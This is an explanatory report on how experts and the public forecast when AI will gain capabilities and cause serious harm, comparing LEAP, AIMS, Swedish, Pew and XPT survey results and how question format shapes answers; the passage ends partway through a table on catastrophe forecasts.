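# How well people judge how soon AI could cause harm, and how expert forecasts compare

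## What does it take to judge how soon AI could cause harm?

Forecasts about AI address two questions that people often confuse: when AI systems will gain abilities they now lack, and when those abilities will do serious damage. Researchers have surveyed specialists on such questions for more than a decade, and the answers still differ widely. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a round of the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, while the median member of the US public said 35%.

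Neither figure is obviously right or wrong. Choosing between them requires defining what counts as an AI-driven event, estimating when AI systems will be able to cause one and how much later it will happen, and finding a way to score a probability for an event that happens once or not at all.

### What counts as harm from AI

Even the claim that no such event has happened yet depends on definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathers the views of 272 experts, includes one anonymous participant's view that severe harm has already occurred. This person estimates that AI-enhanced drones have added between 1,000 and 100,000 casualties to the war between Russia and Ukraine. The estimate is too imprecise to rely on much, but anyone who accepts even the lower end, and who counts harm from a weapon with AI in it as harm by AI, will probably conclude that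 the world passed 50 deaths some time ago. That conclusion doesn't follow if only damage from an AI system's own errors counts. The wording of the LEAP question falls somewhere between these definitions. Its respondents named military systems among the likely causes, but a toll that builds up over years of war is not obviously one event.

The size of the threshold matters as much. Metaculus, a website that combines probabilities posted by volunteers, asked *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The community forecast was 75% at one time. For a question with the same wording but a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, the forecast was 25%. Most of that gap presumably comes from the 200-fold increase in the damage threshold, though some may come from who answered (135 people in one case, 36 in the other).

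### Two dates and the time between them

The *capability date* is the date when an AI system can first do a stated task at a stated standard. The *harm date* is the date when AI first causes damage above a stated threshold. The two dates may be weeks or decades apart.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between three stages of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats skilled people across most non-physical work. Language models drafted the report, which was written for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. In the first stage, the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, widely used products include it, and in the third, its effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. Computer scientists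 usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct.

The length of the gap has varied widely in the past. In American manufacturing, Sarma and colleagues note, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after electricity was first used, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues also point out that dangerous abilities, in hacking or biology for instance, may come before AGI, however it is defined, and may matter before many people have access to them. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 therefore has no grounds for assuming that serious harm is equally far off.

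*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the interval between capability and harm into steps. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. The paper's running example is a criminal who automates targeted phishing emails with a general-purpose model. The capability date is the day a model can write convincing phishing emails. The first harm comes when an employee falls for an email and the criminal gets into the company's files. If the company makes arms, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign state. Any deaths would come later, after that state had copied a weapon or learned how to defeat it.

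People need access to an AI capability before they can cause harm with it, and estimates of how long that takes vary. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. The cost of matching a given level of performance drops quickly once one developer has reached it. By her account, a capability that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* puts the gap between the most advanced and the publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as access, since people can pay to use a company's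 model long before they can run an equivalent one at home.

Access to AI leads to harm only if someone intends damage or puts an AI system where its mistakes are dangerous. LEAP respondents most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The timing of these two harms would depend on different things, because AI can't introduce errors into a power grid until grid operators install it, whereas an attacker doesn't need an operator's permission.

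Some harms also need physical steps. A person with good instructions for making a pathogen still has to obtain materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Toner includes this screening among the measures that could use the buffer well. Bernardi and colleagues sort defences by the point at which they act. In the phishing case, a company can make its staff's contact details hard to find, train them to recognise fraudulent emails, or plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief gains less.

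The date of harm is especially hard to forecast because people build defences in response to forecasts. A warning may turn out false because people believed it and prepared. Toner argues that clearer forecasts of specific capabilities would let defenders start sooner, giving them more time to prepare.

A person can also be right about one date and wrong about the other. Suppose an AI system can first break into a power company's control network unaided in 2028, and the first blackout caused this way to kill 50 people comes in 2038. Ana predicted 2028 for the capability and 2029 for the deaths. She understood the technology but misjudged the attackers, the utilities or both. Ben predicted 2037 and 2038. He got the harm date right only because his two mistakes cancelled out. He put the capability nine years too late and allowed one year between it and the deaths instead of ten. Anyone who graded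 them on the harm date alone would prefer Ben and would then trust him about the next capability.

### How to read a forecast of a year

Ana and Ben each gave a single year, which doesn't show how sure they were. A proper *timeline forecast* is a probability distribution over dates, and forecasters usually summarise it with a few percentiles. For example, a forecaster might give 2035 as her 25th percentile for some harm, 2050 as her median and 2080 as her 75th. This means she thinks the harm has a 25% chance of happening by 2035, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2080. The remaining 25% covers everything later, including never.

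A forecaster who says "the median year is 2050" thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2050 as after it. "Not before 2050" would mean that she sees no chance of it happening earlier. A government that confused the two would dismiss a risk she puts at 50%. The median also doesn't show how wide the forecast is. Another forecaster might give 2046, 2050 and 2055, sharing her median but seeing much less risk in the next ten years, so the early percentile is the useful number for someone planning over that period.

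Real forecasts are also often conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' forecast of when AGI will arrive assumes that this happens. It has a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

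| By | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Rough overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column is approximate, because the product of two medians may not match any one expert's view. Even so, it moves the year when the chance reaches 50% to between 2050 and 2065, but the chance by 2039 is still about 20%.

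The date also depends on the definition. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that met the performance standard only in a laboratory, or at a higher cost, would not count, so the capability could exist before the definition is met.

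A group's median forecast doesn't show how much its members disagree or how unsure each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. For example, they asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

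### How to tell whether a forecaster is any good

Once outcomes are known, a forecasting record can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* means that events happen as often as the person's stated probabilities imply. *Discrimination* means that the person gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

Suppose three people forecast the same ten yes-or-no questions, five of which turn out yes. Dina gives every question a 50% chance. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. Emil gives 80% to five questions, four of which turn out yes, and 20% to the other five, one of which does. He is as well calibrated as Dina, and his forecasts are far more informative. Fay gives 40% to the five events that happen and 5% to the five that don't. Her discrimination is perfect, but her calibration is poor, because the events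 she gave a 40% chance all happened. Someone who knew the order in which AI abilities would arrive, but expected all of them too late, could easily have a record like Fay's.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whose forecast was better, and it can prove a forecast wrong only if that forecast was 0% or 100%. If the LEAP harm event occurs by 2050, the experts' 62% will look better than the public's 35%, but events with a 35% chance happen about one time in three. The event is only about 1.8 times as probable on the experts' figure as on the public's, so an observer who began with no preference between the two figures should end up about 64% confident in the experts'. If the event doesn't occur by 2050, the evidence will favour the public's figure by a similarly small margin.

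Ten outcomes are also too few to say much about a forecaster's accuracy. Even if Emil's 80% is right, exactly four out of five such events will happen only about 41% of the time, and all five about 33% of the time. With a hundred such forecasts, the count would usually fall between 72 and 88, so a forecaster whose "80%" events happened 60% of the time would stand out. But this assumes the questions are independent, and the outcomes of questions about AI tend to be correlated. If progress speeds up across the board, a person who expected slow progress will be wrong on most of them at once, so a hundred questions will provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

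This is why *resolved questions*, those whose outcome is now known, are so valuable. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. Murphy and colleagues try to get more of them by mixing questions about the next year or so with questions about later decades, to learn whether people who are accurate about the near term tend to hold particular views about the long term. The questions have to be worded precisely enough that people who disagree can't both claim to have been right. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI use in school lessons because so many respondents had misread it.

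### Whose judgements

Most of the evidence compares four groups, each selected in a different way. *Superforecasters* qualify by past accuracy. Those in LEAP either finished in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Their skill persisted over several years of that tournament, but the tournament tested them only on geopolitics.

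*Domain experts* qualify through their knowledge of the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and it cautions that expertise in AI research is not expertise in forecasting. LEAP includes economists, industry staff and policy specialists as well as computer scientists. Its organisers listed about 4,000 people, of whom 280 had completed at least one survey by late 2025. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for who chose to reply, and the results barely changed, though weighting can only correct for measured traits.

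*Commentators* are company heads, essayists and prominent sceptics. Nobody chooses them by sampling, and their forecasts circulate because of who they are. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected some examples. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that August that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. Both run companies with a stake in the answer, and neither gave a probability with his statement.

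The *public* in LEAP is about 1,400 Americans, most of whom had shown unusual commitment in the Institute's earlier studies. The researchers weight their answers to match the US population by age, income, education, party and other traits, but this doesn't correct for the group's diligence. The median member spent 29 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about twice as long as the Pew Research Center asks of members of its main opinion panel.

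## How soon does the public expect advanced AI and harm from it?

In a 2023 survey of the US public, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in two years. In a survey of the Swedish public a year later, most people said that machines able to do every human job would never come. Much of this gap comes from how researchers asked the question, since public opinion probably didn't change that much in a year, and two countries with similar access to the technology are unlikely to differ so widely.

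### Surveys that asked for dates

The shortest timelines come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research group, runs on nationally representative samples. It had 3,500 respondents across 2021 and 2023 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 survey asked respondents to guess "how many years from now" the first AGI would be created, and asked the same about human-level AI and artificial superintelligence. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports medians of two years for AGI and five years for each of the others, which would mean AGI in 2025 and superintelligence in 2028. Only 2% thought AGI would never arrive, and 34% thought it already existed.

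For *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults online and on paper between June and October 2024. About a quarter of those invited replied, giving 1,026 responses. Respondents first said whether AI development would produce machines able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans", which is roughly AGI with manual work added. The 28.4% who said yes then chose when they expected this to happen from six periods, ranging from less than a year to more than 20 years. The researchers asked the same two questions about "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control" (33.9% said yes), "a very large increase in unemployment" (40.9%) and several other outcomes.

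| Development | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | Later | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 61.3% |
| Machines that can do all types of jobs | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

Among people who expected AGI, the median answer was 11 to 15 years away. The paper's abstract gives the public's date as more than 20 years away, but only 5.4% of respondents chose that, out of the 28.4% who expected AGI. Among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, the median answer was about 15 years away, though nearly a third chose more than 20.

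About twice as many Swedes expected mass unemployment within ten years as expected machines that could do every job by then. Those answers are compatible, because systems well short of AGI could displace many workers. But more people also expected an uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that match humans at every job, which is harder to explain. At least one respondent in twenty must have expected the superintelligence but not the machines that match humans at every job. Many people probably answered each question separately, without a single picture of the future in mind, although someone could defend that combination by arguing that a superintelligence might be bad at some manual jobs, such as plumbing.

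In an older US survey, published in 2019 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Zhang and Dafoe called this high-level machine intelligence, but surveys of AI researchers reserve that term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard. *High-level machine intelligence*, the survey's chapter on timing, reports that the median American gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, the chance reached 50% in 2026.

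In Toby Walsh's 2018 study, which GovAI cites, readers of a news article about AI also expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than AI experts did. The readers' median year for a 50% chance of it was 2039, while the experts' was 2061. Both results predate ChatGPT, so they are weaker evidence of what people expect now.

All of these questions except the Swedish ones on unemployment and democracy are about when AI will reach certain capabilities. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, published in April 2025, came closer to measuring when people expect harm. It found that 35% of US adults believed AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, 18% thought this unlikely, and nearly half took neither side. Pew chose the 20-year period, so the answers don't show how soon within it people expected harm. The survey also set no threshold for "major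 harm", which matters because answers can depend on how severe the harm must be. For example, 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the 20 years, whereas about 39% of Swedes expected a "very large" rise in unemployment over the same length of time.

### Why the answers contradict each other

Undefined terms explain part of the AIMS result. The Sentience Institute left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined because it wanted a baseline of what the words meant to people. The 34% who said AGI already existed in 2023 presumably had something like ChatGPT in mind. Another question found that 24% thought superintelligence already existed, which few specialists would have accepted on any definition. The headline figures are also in some doubt, because the Institute calls them medians in its summary and modes (the most common answers) in its detailed text. "Two years"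 can't be the most common answer if a third of the sample said "now" and their answers count as zero.

But giving people a definition doesn't reliably lead them to expect advanced AI later. Zhang and Dafoe supplied one, and their respondents still saw a 54% chance of such AI within ten years, by 2028. In a 2017 pilot on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, they used a different definition, AI with "the intelligence of an average human being". The median answer was not much lower, at 44% by 2027.

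Zhang and Dafoe concluded from this, and from the size of the gap between the public and experts, that definitions probably didn't cause the gap. Its size now looks like weaker evidence for that. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Fors Connolly and colleagues discuss, the year for a 50% chance was 2047 when the question concerned every task and 2116 when it concerned every occupation. If describing nearly the same thing in two ways can shift specialists' forecasts by 69 years, it can shift laypeople's too. The Swedish question was about jobs, and Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect this made their respondents more sceptical.

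The answer options are a less promising explanation for Swedish caution. People who are unsure often choose answers near the middle of a scale, but five of the six periods on the Swedish form lay within the next 20 years, so this would have made their dates earlier. The yes-or-no format can't account for much of the caution either. It does leave out a good deal of moderate belief, since a Swede who put the chance at 40% would presumably have ticked "will not". In the US survey, however, three quarters of respondents gave at least a 70% chance by 2068. Nearly all of them would have ticked "will" on the Swedish form, whereas only 28.4% of Swedish respondents did.

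How the surveys treated doubters matters more. The AIMS question assumed that somebody would create AGI and asked when. The Swedish form first let people answer that it would not happen, and the 71.6% who did were not asked for a date. The same data can therefore produce opposite headlines, depending on whether doubters are counted. Among Swedes who expected machines that can do all jobs, the median estimate was 11 to 15 years, but the median answer among all respondents was never. Many Americans who wrote "two years" or "five years" would probably have picked "will not" if the form had offered it. Still, Swedes who gave a date chose later ones than the AIMS sample did, so the treatment of doubters can't fully explain the difference either.

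No survey here put the same question to Swedes and Americans, so it is unclear how much of the difference is national. The make-up of the samples probably contributed little. In Sweden, neither education nor gender correlated significantly with the dates that believers chose. Older people expected mass unemployment and superintelligence somewhat sooner, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly expected superintelligence slightly later. In GovAI's sample, the 195 Americans with a computer science or engineering degree were only a little more cautious than the rest about 2028 (50% against 54%), though the gap widened for 2068 (73% against 88%). These differences are too small to explain the gap between an answer of "two years" and one of "never". The low Swedish response rate is a bigger concern, because people with no interest in AI may have ignored the invitation, and their views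 are unknown.

Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* compares AIMS answers from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and finds that Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner, with a median of five years in 2023. But this shift over time doesn't explain the contradiction between the surveys, because the Swedish survey is the most recent and has the longest timelines.

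The most likely remaining explanations are how the surveys treated doubters and how they worded the milestone. Differences between the countries may also contribute, by an unknown amount. A researcher could settle most of this cheaply by randomly assigning people in one national sample to answer either the AIMS question or the Swedish one.

### Asking for a year and asking for a chance

A survey can ask how likely something is by a given year (the fixed-date format) or by what year it will reach a given likelihood (the fixed-probability format). A perfectly consistent person would give equivalent answers to both. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system.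 Each person saw one of the two formats. The study provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it tests whether the question format changes people's answers.

| Median answer | Public | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that such a system existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
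| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2075 | 2100 |

The answers in the two halves of the table are inconsistent. Researchers gave a 70% chance by 2100 when asked for a probability, but when asked for a date, they chose 2100 as the year by which the chance would reach 90%. The public was less consistent, giving a 60% chance by 2100 in the first format and a 90% chance by 2075 in the second.

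One likely cause is that people in the fixed-probability group couldn't answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents for the chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience, and the public's median answer was 25%. Someone who gives that answer can't name a year by which the chance of subjective experience reaches 90%, because they think it will never exceed 75%. About half the public was in this position, but the form required a year, so they gave one. The same may well have happened with the AIMS question, which asked everyone to guess.

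Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the years at which the curves reached 50%. Those years didn't differ significantly between formats, or between the public and the researchers. The format seems to distort the middle of a forecast less than its far end, so a median year is safer to quote than a 90% year.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers also responded differently to the two formats, both on every forecasting question in the survey and in pilot studies. Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of answers, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't show which format came closer to what the researchers thought.

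### Very small chances

The largest effect of this kind is on estimates of extinction risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts estimated long-term risks to humanity. Alongside the tournament, the Institute surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates and, as Bridget Williams notes, mostly from the UK and the US. Answering in percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

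In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn one day becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median chance of extinction by 2100 fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it fell to 1 in 30 million. The AI figure is about 600,000 times lower than the 2% from the first method, and lower than the chance of a newborn becoming president.

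The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. Format has some effect by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", so a person trying to express a fixed level of worry might choose a smaller number when writing odds. This effect seems far too small to account for a factor of 600,000. The examples probably explain much of the difference, because they showed people that they could give numbers such as 1 in 10 million and roughly what those numbers meant.

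Readers disagreed about this in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that presented the tournament's report. One argued that odds alone would be enough to produce the effect, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other remote chances, and percentages used for elections. Another proposed an experiment to separate the two causes, in which one group would see the rare events as percentages and another would see only common events as odds. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team and guessed that it would be smaller for experts and superforecasters.

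The lower figure is not reliable evidence of the public's real view, because a list of options that runs down to 1 in 10 million encourages tiny answers, just as a percentage scale encourages whole percentages. Someone who considers extinction by AI possible but very unlikely can honestly answer 1% on the percentage scale and 1 in a million on the list. The effect is probably weaker for events that people consider likely, since someone who expects AGI within a few years has no reason to answer 1 in a million. It most affects estimates of rare, extreme harms, which are the poll results that get the most attention.

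Survey answers also depend on whether the question names AI. For Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people listed, without prompting, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% of British adults would mention AI, about as many as would mention natural disasters. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The two countries may differ, and the AIMS statement has no deadline, but much of the gap probably reflects the difference between already having a worry and agreeing with one when it is suggested. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Sentience Institute reports that 71% supported government regulation to slow AI down, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition, for a total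 of 108%.

### An hour of argument

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examined how much hearing a case for danger can change such estimates, using a survey of an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

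Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched by the researchers. Their mean answer rose about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, a larger jump that partly reflects the width of the ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The groups had started with similar estimates. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but an hour with one speaker is a weak basis for greater confidence about humanity's future.

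This audience was not representative of the public. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate before anyone spoke was already about 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 to a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development. The study's two researchers had no comparison group and did not check whether the new estimates lasted until the following week. One of them was the speaker, so some people may have raised their answers out of politeness. The researchers asked for a probability without a date, so the answers can't show whether people came to expect disaster sooner or only thought it more likely.

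An hour of argument from a committed advocate raised the Harvard audience's mean estimate by about an eighth of its starting value, whereas the change of format and the list of rare events cut the XPT survey's median probability of AI-caused extinction by a factor of about 600,000. The comparison is rough, since an estimate that starts near 50% can at most double. That audience may also have been harder to move because many of them already knew the arguments. Most people who answer a national poll don't know them, and their first answer is more likely to depend on how the question is presented.

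### Reading a poll about AI dates

Headlines often treat the share of people who expect something as a probability. The Swedish 28.4% is a share. If every believer were certain and every doubter saw no chance, the average probability would be 28%. If believers put the chance at 55% and doubters at 45%, the share would still be 28.4%, but the average probability would be 48%. A government that wanted to know how seriously citizens took the risk would need to ask each of them for a probability, despite the format problems that such questions bring.

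Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than the individual percentages or dates. Pew asked US adults and AI experts the same question about major harm, and 35% of the adults and 20% of the experts expected it. The vagueness of "major harm" affects both figures. The shift to earlier expected dates between the 2021 and 2023 AIMS waves is informative for a similar reason, although ChatGPT may have changed how people understood the questions as well as what they expected to happen.

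A single year from a poll supports only limited conclusions. The answer "two years to AGI" is good evidence that many Americans in 2023 felt advanced AI was close or already here, but poor evidence that they expected any particular machine by 2025. It is even weaker evidence about harm, which the question didn't mention. Dreksler and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in their forecasts from 0 to 100, and the public's median was 52, about the same as the researchers'. Readers could see how firm a date was if pollsters reported such a rating next to it and asked a second random group the question in another format.

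## How do expert forecasts differ from what the public expects?

LEAP asks AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the US public identical questions, so differences between the groups can't come from wording. Different wording probably did cause much of the gap between the Swedish and American polls. On most questions, the public expects AI to advance and spread more slowly than the experts do. The public also thinks a deadly AI accident or attack is less likely, but is more pessimistic than the experts about AI's effect on the country.

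### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. About once a month it sends out a survey of five or six questions, each with background figures and a rule for deciding the outcome. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Murphy and colleagues looked for experts a policymaker would be likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at companies that build large models, and researchers at policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. By late 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. Policy specialists were the largest group, at 119, but the researchers weight the four fields equally.

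For the public sample, the researchers invited about 2,600 people from the Institute's earlier projects on a paid-survey site. Too few Republicans over 50 and too few people with no education beyond high school responded, so the researchers ran two more rounds of invitations for those groups. They then weighted the responses, so that an older Republican might count as two people and a young graduate as half of one. They set the weights by raking, a standard polling method that adjusts for one trait at a time, repeatedly, until the sample matches the US population on all the chosen traits.

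Carelessness probably explains little of the gap between public and expert forecasts, even though members of the public earn only $8 a survey and experts earn about $167. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with members who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

### Experts expect more from AI than the public does

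Across the first three surveys, the public's median implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%, according to the Institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

| Forecast | Median or average expert | Median or average member of the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
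| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity or cars did, by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

Both figures for work hours may be a little low, because everyone saw a starting value of 2%, which the economists who produced it later revised to about 4%.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the AIMS survey's median of two years to AGI, unless many AIMS respondents took AGI to mean something like ChatGPT. LEAP's questions are about specific consequences, such as the share of taxi rides without a driver, and someone could believe that AGI is almost here and still expect taxis to have human drivers in 2030.

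The gap between experts and the public has grown slightly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's importance in 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The public also expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2037, seven years later than the experts do.

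### A deadly or very costly event by 2050

In the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026, experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public gave 35%, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both see a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by each group's chance that the event happens at all gives a rough overall chance for each date.

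| By the end of | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| 2035 | 31% | 35% |
| 2050 | 62% | 70% |

As with the AGI forecast, multiplying medians is only approximate, and the error can be large. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event by 2050 at 20%, 62% and 90%. They put the chance that it comes by 2035, if it happens by 2050, at 50%, 80% and 20% respectively. The two medians are 62% and 50%, which multiply to 31%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives chances for 2035 of 10%, 50% and 18%, with a median of 18%. In other cases the product of the medians could equally be too low, and we would need the individual answers to check.

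Even with that uncertainty, the experts see a substantial risk of serious harm from AI, about 15% within five and a half years, which is close to the chance of rolling a six on a die. They also expect this harm before AGI. If the yearly risk stays steady after 2035, their forecasts imply that the chance of a major harm event passes 50% in the mid-2040s, while the overall chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until after 2050. So most of the danger they foresee over the next two decades comes from systems that fall short of AGI.

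The experts' median forecasts imply that, if no such event has happened yet, the yearly risk is about 3% up to 2031, 5% from 2032 to 2035 and 4% after that. The risk doesn't climb steeply as AI systems become more capable and more widely used, perhaps because the experts think defences will roughly keep pace. Or the medians may combine two groups, one that expects a disaster soon and one that doubts it will come at all.

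The threshold of 50 deaths is low. A crash that killed everyone on a full medium-sized airliner would pass it, and the panel named transport accidents as a possible cause, though not one of the most likely. The money threshold is much harder to reach. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. To reach the threshold, a single event would have to cost more than the cybercrime losses that experts expect the FBI to record in a whole year. Thousands of separate AI-assisted frauds could cost as much without counting as an event. The question is also worded as though the event has yet to happen, which rules out counting the drone casualties in Ukraine.

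Experts expect governments to act before such a disaster. They give a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

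A larger share of the public than of the experts expected major harm in Pew's poll, but this may not contradict LEAP, because the two measured different things. Pew counted people who called harm likely, whereas LEAP's figures are typical probabilities. Many of Pew's respondents may also have taken the question as asking whether AI would be bad for humanity overall, and experts are more optimistic than the public about that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive. A person can, without contradiction, expect AI to cause a disaster that kills 50 people and to save far more lives, and LEAP's experts seem to hold a similar view. In LEAP's next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without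 Happiness*, forecasters associated rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases.

### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

The ninth wave also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million people, about 16 million times the smaller threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate forecasts for a world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 ("slow" progress) and one where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work ("rapid" progress). The median expert's answers were:

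| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
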